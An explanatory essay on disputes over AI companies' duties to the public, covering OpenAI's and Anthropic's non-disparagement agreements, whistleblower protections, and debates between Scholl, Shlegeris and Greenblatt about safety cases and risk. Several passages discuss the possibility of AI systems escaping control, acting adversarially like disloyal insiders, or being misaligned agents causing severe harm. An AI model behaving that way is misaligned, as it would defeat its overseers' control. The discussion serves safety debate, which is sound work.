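One of the authors pointed to a clause in which the employee agrees "not to interfere with OpenAI's relationship" with staff, founders, suppliers, investors and others. After looking up "interference", the author understood it to mean, in contracts, anything that disrupts or damages a business. Hilton thought the clause was only meant to stop people from stealing OpenAI's business relationships. On 1 June the authors added a note to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* describing his view and saying that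 they were not lawyers, were not confident he was wrong, and would update the post if they came to agree with him.

Hilton's reading fits the wording better, since the clause lists particular relationships and does not mention the company's value. His reading removes most of the support for the claim about regulation, but not for the claim about evaluations, because a separate sentence in the contract banned disparaging statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". As another commenter noted, someone could reasonably fear that this covered a safety evaluation in which OpenAI did much worse than its competitors. The contract also made anyone who broke it liable for all the damages OpenAI might incur, with no upper limit.

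### Whether the agreements changed anyone's behaviour

Hilton also doubted that the agreements had much effect on people in policy and evaluation jobs. Such people already have a reason not to attack companies in public, because they don't want to look partisan. Several of the jobs required them to give up their equity in AI companies anyway. He would have been surprised if they had felt particularly constrained in their official duties.

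A reader answered that an official who rarely criticises companies may still need to do so on an important occasion, when a hidden personal incentive matters most. Hilton agreed and said his first comment had been too strong. He called it highly inappropriate for OpenAI to have issued the agreements so widely and in secret, and thought the damage was greater when the person was prominent and credible. He still maintained that criticising OpenAI was not part of most of these jobs. Enforcing an agreement would have looked terrible for the company, so the agreement's main effect depended on how constrained each person felt, and some may not have noticed the clause.

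A former employee who had gone on to work at the model-testing nonprofit METR said they had signed the agreement but assumed the clause could not cover true or reasonable criticism. They could not recall fear of financial penalties ever affecting a decision. Signing probably still had some effect, because they wanted a reputation for keeping agreements so that AI companies would share confidential information. In their experience, other things discouraged criticism more. Ordinary confidentiality agreements already barred people from sharing anything they had learned inside a company. Companies could also retaliate informally, for example by becoming less willing to collaborate on research. And many researchers wanted to be neutral experts, not campaigners.

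This account, from one person, suggests that lifting the non-disparagement clause would not let people say as much as the post implied. The same person favoured clear protection for employees who report safety concerns, even if they disclose confidential information to do so. They also liked the idea of letting employees anonymously attach caveats to a company's most important public statements. A promise in a responsible scaling policy to pause development at a given level of ability would be an excellent candidate for such caveats.

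Some readers disagreed about whether people who had taken public roles without mentioning an agreement had breached the public's trust. One wanted positive evidence before making such a serious charge, such as a later discovery that someone had said something bland about OpenAI while knowing of a problem that only the non-disparagement clause stopped them from mentioning. Another replied that outsiders could almost never get such evidence, because someone who keeps quiet under a contract looks just like someone with nothing critical to say.

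Scholl proposed a standard that avoids this difficulty because it does not require proof that an obligation changed a person's conduct. He wrote that active non-disparagement obligations seemed "clearly disqualifying" for most policy and evaluation roles, so he would expect people in those roles to want to clear the matter up. The standard resembles a rule against judges hearing cases that involve companies they own shares in, which applies even to judges who would have ruled fairly. It was also fairly easy to meet by then if, as Piper reported, former employees could get a release by asking. It was harder for people with mutual agreements, which OpenAI had excluded from its offer.

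### How many people were still silenced

Piper joined the discussion to dispute the suspicion that OpenAI had released only a few people. She said that everyone she knew of who had signed after 2019 had received the release email, except those with mutual agreements. People who had signed earlier did not reliably get the email, but in every case she knew of, OpenAI released them when they wrote to its human resources department.

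Someone asked how Piper could be confident about the releases, since people still under the agreement could not say so. She had been in touch with around half a dozen former employees beforehand, and all later told her they had been released. They had nothing obvious in common that would have let OpenAI single them out. Nobody had told her they were left out, and she thought it reasonably likely that such a person would have contacted her anonymously. She added that breaking a public promise to release people would have been unpopular, hard to hide and of little use to OpenAI. She guessed that the policy staff named in the post had all been released, if they had ever signed.

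People who talk to journalists may not be typical, but Piper's evidence is still much better than the post's inference, from the small number of public announcements, that OpenAI had not written to everyone. Hilton listed other explanations for the silence, including lingering legal uncertainty and a wish to stay out of a controversy. Scholl thanked Piper for the context and agreed that silence from rank-and-file employees was unsurprising, but he was still surprised that people in policy and evaluation jobs had said so little.

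One former employee described a problem that neither side had considered. OpenAI had released this person from the promise not to criticise it, but not from the promise to keep the agreement secret, so announcing the release would have revealed the agreement. The person stayed quiet, asked human resources for permission to mention the agreement, and received it. They had worked at OpenAI in 2017, when it was a nonprofit and employees had no equity to lose. Some people who left later received a broader email saying that OpenAI did not intend to enforce the agreement at all. A canary that says only "I am free to criticise OpenAI" might avoid the problem, because it does not reveal whether there was ever an agreement.

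*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* prompted several people to come forward. Its first version named nine former employees as examples of people in leadership positions. Chris Painter of METR, Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Safety Institute and Remco Zwetsloot of the Horizon Institute for Public Service then reported that they had not signed, and Beth Barnes of METR reported having recently been released from the agreement. Their names were then removed, according to a footnote. Another footnote lists Kokotajlo, who refused to sign, and Gretchen Krueger, Cullen O'Keefe and Evan Hubinger, who either did not sign or never received the agreement. Holden Karnofsky, a former OpenAI board member, confirmed that he had not signed.

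At least a third of the nine people the post named as examples had never signed a non-disparagement agreement. The proposal brought this out, as intended, but only after readers could have assumed from the nine people's job histories that all of them had signed. Five names stayed in the post, which is not evidence that those people signed anything.

### Anthropic's agreements

That summer the dispute spread to Anthropic. The LessWrong user habryka, citing private information, reported in *Habryka's Shortform Feed* that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret, and had offered at least one a significant financial incentive to do so. He knew of no case where it had threatened to withhold vested equity.

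Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had never tied such agreements to vested equity, but had routinely included non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic now thought this conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms since 1 June. That was two days after the canary post appeared, but the news about OpenAI could explain the timing equally well. He wrote that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the agreements against people raising safety concerns. He regretted that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them.

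habryka objected that the agreements he had seen were perfectly clear and forbade people to mention them. A former employee confirmed that their own agreement had explicitly done this, and added that Anthropic had since released them from it entirely. McCandlish then said he was not claiming that Anthropic had never offered a confidential agreement, only that everyone could now talk about having signed one. Asked to confirm plainly that some employees had signed secret agreements, he gave no further answer in the thread. aysja wanted to know whether all departing employees had been asked to sign and, if not, how Anthropic had chosen.

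Anthropic's practice seems to have been milder than OpenAI's, because severance is new money that a person can turn down, whereas OpenAI threatened pay that people had already earned. One startup founder found both a non-disparagement clause and a secrecy clause in two standard severance templates. A person who had left Anthropic in June 2023 and a current employee both said the company had never offered them such an agreement. Another former employee had signed a secret one in 2022 but did not think the company had behaved that badly. The secrecy still caused the problem described in the canary post, since outsiders could not tell who had agreed to keep quiet.

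McCandlish also pointed to an anonymous line for reporting breaches of Anthropic's scaling policy. Another employee said it ran on an outside platform that people could still access after leaving the company. A reader asked for a way to take complaints about the chief executive, Dario Amodei, to a board member other than him or his sister and co-founder, Daniela Amodei. The employee agreed to suggest this.

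### Whistleblower rules

In June 2024 a group of current and former AI workers complained publicly that OpenAI had used aggressive tactics to stop employees from voicing concerns. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes a *New York Times* report that cites the non-disparagement agreements as one example of these tactics.

California later gave some employees legal protection through its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. The act bars developers of the largest AI models from using contracts or policies to stop certain safety staff from reporting a violation of the act or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company who can act on the report. Large developers must also give them a way to report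 anonymously within the company. The act does not give former employees a general right to criticise a company in public, the right OpenAI's agreements had taken away.

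## Views on what AI companies owe the public

Scholl thinks AI companies owe the public much more than the law requires, above all a frank account of how dangerous their work is. He has made this case in forum replies, mostly from 2024 and 2025, and no known essay of his brings it together.

In early 2025 someone suggested that critics were paying too much attention to particular people and companies. Scholl replied that he hadn't noticed such intense attention, but that some was justified because a company's reputation could affect how governments treat it. He argued that officials may regulate AI companies like technology startups if the companies seem responsible and earnest, but may otherwise see them more as private citizens building weapons of mass destruction. He therefore thought it useful to spread information about how hard the companies were really trying.

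### Absolute and relative safety

In 2024 Scholl objected to one word in *Buck's Shortform* (2019), the running thread of Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research. Shlegeris had sorted safety techniques by how much risk a developer would accept. A cautious developer wants less than a 1% chance that its AI systems escape in their first year of use. The "rushed reasonable developer" accepts much more risk because it is in too much of a hurry to take proper care.

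Scholl disliked the word "reasonable", as he disliked Anthropic's use of "responsible", because he did not want people to confuse strategies that are only "marginally less disastrous" than the alternatives with strategies that are reasonable in an absolute sense. He thought that building a superintelligence without erring well on the side of caution could at best be less disastrous.

Shlegeris answered that a developer that minimises total risk is acting reasonably, even if it would have acted differently in a better situation or if earlier mistakes created its current one. He added that he meant artificial general intelligence, not wildly superintelligent AI, which he said even a rushed developer should try to avoid building.

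Scholl agreed that minimising total risk was good even when every option was awful, but he still worried about disclosure. He wrote that a company in that position needs to say so, "so others don't mistakenly conclude you have things handled". He thought AI companies had strong reasons not to admit it, and that talk of small relative improvements made the overall danger easier to hide. Shlegeris called this "very fair" and thought it very likely that the companies would keep misleading people about the absolute risk.

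By the end, they disagreed about little except the word itself. Shlegeris judged a decision by the options available, while Scholl worried about what the public would infer from the praise. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, from July 2026, shows why that matters. It ranked Anthropic first of nine companies. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*, Anthropic led in five of the six categories, but its overall grade was only a C+, and no company earned an A in any category. Anthropic could truthfully advertise first place, but anyone who heard only that would think better of its safety than someone who also heard the grade.

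Some people think relative improvement is the better goal. In a March 2025 discussion of Anthropic's strategy, one participant guessed, with very low confidence, that a well-run one-year pause at a fairly competent company would cut the risk from about 40% to 20%, and considered this a better aim than getting the risk below 5%. That plan may be right, but a company that followed it would still be running a 20% risk, and Scholl's point is that it should tell people so.

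### Aircraft and safety cases

Other dangerous industries, such as aviation and nuclear power, commonly use safety cases to argue about absolute risk. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The developer typically writes it before a major decision, such as whether to release a product. An independent party then reviews it, and the developer shares it with the decision-maker, such as a board or a regulator. A safety case assesses one system, unlike a scaling policy, which sets rules for a whole company.

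In the summer or autumn of 2024, Shlegeris argued that people in AI safety were relying too heavily on this model. Ryan Greenblatt, his colleague at Redwood, explained the argument to Scholl. An aircraft has a huge number of parts, but engineers can understand and test them, so the main task is to keep failures rare in normal operation. An AI system may consist of a few components that nobody understands, and the danger may come from the AI itself. Greenblatt thought making AI safe had more in common with guarding against disloyal insiders.

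Scholl accepted that nobody yet knew how to prevent AI systems from becoming adversarial, and that strong safety cases would be hard to make until someone did. But he called this "a skill issue, not an inherent property of the domain", and said alignment research had traditionally aimed to gain that skill. He also doubted that AI systems were simpler than aircraft in any way that mattered. Whether a system's goals are stable, and whether anyone could detect ill intent in it, seemed to him far more complicated than aeroplane parts.

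Shlegeris conceded that he had assumed developers must treat AI as an adversary, and thanked Scholl for pointing out the other possibility. He agreed that the situation was horrifying and inconsistent with how cautiously people treat aircraft. His concession means that the lack of good safety cases is a poor excuse for lowering the standard, since that lack could equally be a reason to wait. It doesn't show that the missing skill is attainable.

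Scholl complained that estimates of AI risk mostly amounted to someone saying they didn't know, but that there was probably a double-digit chance of extinction. Greenblatt thought developers could do better. He guessed that they could probably make a safety case that got the risk down to around 1–5%, even for very powerful AI systems that were basically black boxes, though not for arbitrarily powerful ones, and that the necessary measures might be fairly expensive. He thought a risk of that size could be worth accepting in some circumstances, such as an imminent war, but he called it horrifying and said it required vastly more investment.

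If every flight carried a 1–5% risk of a crash, an airline with 1,000 flights a day would lose 10 to 50 aircraft a day. Nobody would accept that for ordinary travel, so Greenblatt's argument depends on the alternative being worse, and who decides that there is an emergency matters a great deal. One participant in the discussion could imagine agreeing with a company that went ahead at more than 5% risk because another country was a month away from having a robot army ready to invade. Another thought nobody should rely on such a claim until several sources had confirmed it and attempts at diplomacy and sabotage had failed.

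Independent review could guard against a company inventing its own emergency. But one commenter warned that if the law lets a regulator decide what counts as an adequate safety case, politicians can press the regulator to approve a weak one in the national interest. The commenter thought a law listing specific duties would be less flexible but more resistant to such pressure.

Scholl was much less hopeful than Greenblatt about existing methods. Sometime between November 2024 and early 2025, he put the chance that "prosaic" techniques (roughly, extensions of the methods developers already use) would be enough to solve alignment at about 15%. He gave the figure while discussing whether training AI for lethal or adversarial purposes would increase the risk, and he guessed that it would somewhat. If prosaic techniques do work, he expected this to be mainly because training constrains how powerful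 models behave, so training them to be lethal would leave more room for things to go wrong.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had gradually dropped their bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026 and were now seeking defence partnerships.

Scholl's 15% is a guess, and he offered no calculation for it. It does not imply an 85% chance of extinction, because researchers might find better techniques or companies might not build the most dangerous systems. It is still hard to reconcile with Greenblatt's 1–5%. Part of the difference may be that Greenblatt excluded arbitrarily powerful systems, while Scholl stated no such limit. Greenblatt was also counting on measures that would limit the harm a misaligned system could do, so he could be right about the risk even if alignment is hard.

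Later in 2025 Scholl questioned a post about Anthropic's safety strategy. Its author believed that the planned work could "almost entirely mitigate" one risk even without further breakthroughs. The risk was that Anthropic would unwittingly put misaligned AI agents, about as capable as human experts, in a position to cause severe harm. Scholl found the post helpful for understanding the strategy, but it contained little argument that the strategy would work, and he called the author's claim "wildly overconfident". He also endorsed a point by habryka, who doubted that the approach would let Anthropic change course adequately if it had to. habryka had missed a section in which the company said it hoped to do so, but that section doesn't resolve the doubt.

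### Imagining how people would react

A company might accept that its work is dangerous and still defend it as the best available choice. At some point between 2020 and 2024, after someone called it a misconception that OpenAI's leaders dismissed existential risk, Scholl asked the company why its leaders then considered it morally acceptable to build "something which might well end life on Earth".

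In reply, he was told that many people, at OpenAI and elsewhere, expect dangerous AI to arrive mostly through progress in hardware and research outside the company. They therefore care more about who builds it, and how, than about whether OpenAI brings it somewhat closer. They also tend to think that alignment is less risky than critics believe, that conflict between countries matters more, and that researchers can make little useful progress on alignment so far in advance. This moral defence depends on those predictions being accurate.

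Around the start of 2025, a LessWrong user demanded that critics of Anthropic either produce a model "with numbers" showing that supporting the company was a bad bet or admit that they were confused. Scholl answered that some ethical considerations matter even though they are hard to quantify. As an example, he gave the rule of thumb of imagining, before doing something, how people would react if they learned of it. He guessed that the reaction to creating minds vastly smarter than any person, with a double-digit chance of killing everyone, would include "literal worldwide riots". He thought a developer should usually give that reaction more weight than its own rough estimate of costs and benefits.

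One reader asked whether Scholl would also have predicted worldwide riots against the creators of nuclear weapons, which the reader estimated had a single-digit percentage chance of killing everyone. The reader thought people do not react to extinction risks in proportion to their size. Others thought the cases were different. The public learned about the bomb's creators too late to stop them, and countries built nuclear weapons mainly to deter others from using theirs, whereas AI companies have commercial reasons to keep building more powerful systems and to use them.

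A commenter tested that distinction by imagining two bombs, each with a 10% chance of killing everyone. Otherwise, Alice's would cure cancer, and Bob's would sit unused and deter his enemies. The commenter doubted that ordinary people would be furious with Alice but forgive Bob. That seems right, and it weakens the appeal to deterrence. But it doesn't make the nuclear comparison a good objection to Scholl, because people might well be furious with both Alice and Bob.

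Another commenter, Nathan Helm-Burger, pointed out that technology leaders had already told the world roughly what Scholl described, and nobody had rioted. More evidence for his point came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that Coxon had spent three years as a researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, and accused both of caring more about beating their competitors than about safety. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then wrote publicly that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. The author Cal Newport responded with *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, but worldwide riots did not follow.

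Scholl's prediction therefore looks wrong, at least for people who merely hear such a figure. One of his defenders argued that people would react only once they understood the stakes, but a prediction with that condition is very hard to test. The rule of thumb is more persuasive as a question about consent. If a company expects that people would object if they understood its plans, it has a reason to doubt its right to impose the risk, whether or not they would protest. Public calm doesn't settle whether people consent, since they may be calm because they don't believe the warning.

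Knight Lee, another LessWrong user, liked the rule but thought Anthropic might satisfy it. Lee argued that the company had held back its newer models until OpenAI started the race by releasing ChatGPT, and may have lost the lead as a result. Lee thought that if Anthropic stopped competing now, its rivals would build advanced AI just as fast and Anthropic would lose its funding. Lee estimated that the world spends $0.1 billion on AI safety and $200 billion on making AI more capable. On those figures, a company that added $1 billion to each would multiply safety spending by 11 and increase capability spending by 0.5%.

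Lee's arithmetic holds only if progress is proportional to money and Anthropic's spending doesn't push its rivals to spend more. If competition from Anthropic makes OpenAI release models sooner or with less testing, the true figure is higher than 0.5%. Lee admitted to being unsure. Even if the argument justifies Anthropic's existence, the company could still have a duty to tell people about the risk it is taking on their behalf.

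### Money and motives

A company's account of its own risk is less convincing if the people who prepare it would lose money by reporting bad news. In 2024 Scholl wrote that the people who most obviously influenced how a company evaluated risk were its leaders and safety staff, including red-teamers. He had heard that even they received equity, and job listings at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI seemed to confirm this. aysja wrote that this matters because a pause of months or years could destroy the company whose shares they own.

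The sums at stake for employees have grown. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). An employee who owned 0.001% of the company would have held $15 million in shares, and would lose $5 million if a pause cut the price by a third. This does not show that money has biased anyone's safety judgement. Equity can also give staff a reason to prevent a disaster that would ruin the company, but a false alarm costs them money too, and that loss would come sooner.

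Scholl questioned Holden Karnofsky about his conflict of interest in an undated EA Forum thread. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and has disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He had written that Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, would benefit from less ambiguity about his role in its funding decisions. Scholl replied that the conflict seemed more alarming if Karnofsky was influencing national policy. He guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people who would lose the most money if AI development paused, and asked whether he was doing anything about it, such as trying to turn equity into cash.

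Karnofsky answered that his wife was not planning to sell all her equity, and that the decision was hers. The shares carried important voting rights, so selling or donating them all could affect how Anthropic was governed. He also doubted that giving them up would make much difference to his conflict of interest, because he could not claim to be impartial while married to the company's president, whether or not she held equity. He said she might still sell or donate all of it later.

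Karnofsky's answer was candid, and his point about voting rights is serious. His argument about marriage is less reassuring. A personal tie that would remain after any sale is a reason for him to stay out of some decisions, or for others to discount his advice, but it doesn't make a large financial stake harmless. The issue came up again in 2026, when he argued from inside Anthropic for dropping its promise to pause unilaterally.

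Also in 2024, Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, published a post arguing that the AI safety community was too inclined to seek power. Scholl said this might well be true, but found it a "pretty glaring" omission that Ngo had not grappled with his own employer's ambitions. He thought OpenAI was seeking vastly more power than any other group in history. Scholl appreciated a note Ngo added to the post, but thought it understated how unusual the situation was, since much of what Ngo called power-seeking consisted of people trying to stop Ngo and his colleagues.

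Orpheus16, another LessWrong user, agreed that OpenAI probably benefits if the safety community has little influence, but thought Ngo was saying what he believed rather than trying to help his employer. This is a fairer version of the complaint. Scholl acknowledged that Ngo's job does not make his argument wrong, but readers needed to know about the job to judge whether he had picked the right target.

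Scholl went further in judging Dario Amodei. In March 2025, Raemon wrote that Anthropic's leaders were at least trying, fairly earnestly, to do good within their worldview. Scholl replied that this was probably true of most people, including most of those who have done the greatest harm in history. People can use a worldview to guide their choices, but they can also construct one afterwards to justify what they already wanted to do.

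One way to tell the difference is to check whether the views are coherent. Scholl said he could not do that for Amodei's views on alignment. After much searching, he had found only one thing Amodei had written on the subject, an early paper called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and he invited counterexamples. He also thought Amodei almost always steered interviews from alignment to misuse, meaning people using AI to do harm. Scholl guessed that Amodei had after-the-fact justifications and no coherent position on alignment.

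Raemon thought another explanation was more likely, though without great confidence. In this explanation, Amodei was really worried about misuse, made important decisions on that basis, and did not believe alignment was very hard. Scholl accepted that Amodei cared about misuse, but would not use the word "believe" for his view of alignment's difficulty. Scholl thought that if Amodei had real arguments that alignment was easy, he would probably have mentioned them by then. Raemon did not think this undermined the explanation.

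Raemon's account is more plausible as a description of Amodei himself. Busy executives often act on beliefs they have never written down, and their silence is weak evidence that they lack such beliefs. Scholl is more convincing about what a chief executive owes the public. If Amodei's company imposes a risk on everyone because he thinks alignment is manageable, people can reasonably expect to see his reasons.

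Amodei has since published a long essay on AI risk, *The Adolescence of Technology*, so the record Scholl judged is out of date. The essay did not satisfy Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei had essentially affirmed his commitment to racing, on the ground that others would go ahead regardless.

### The November 2026 statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic went public, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also accuse it of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public, and conclude that it is "not a safe AI company". The center's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), contrasts that branding with what it calls a reckless attempt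 to build self-improving AI and consolidate power.

The complaint about branding is close to what Scholl called safetywashing in 2022, and the verdict is the kind of absolute judgment he wanted people to make. The signatories single out Anthropic because they believe that, unlike its rivals, it presents itself as a safety company. Scholl has criticized OpenAI in similar terms. The statement does not rebut Shlegeris's argument, since an unsafe company can still be choosing the least dangerous option open to it.

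*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the center also accused Anthropic of dropping its commitments to pause unilaterally and of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. Anthropic did drop those commitments. On the lobbying charge, Joseph Miller had told Scholl in 2024 that Anthropic lobbied against letting California enforce liability under SB 1047 before any harm occurred. However, some of the company's employees publicly supported the bill.

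The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. They also include Geoffrey Irving and Gretchen Krueger, who had clarified their position during the dispute over OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, signed too. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, said that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything". The number of signatories is therefore poor evidence for any particular one of Scholl's arguments, because someone can object to one company's power without fearing extinction.

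Scholl is not among the roughly 90 people listed when the statement came out. By 24 November it had more than 1,000 signatories, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks. He has made no known public comment on it.
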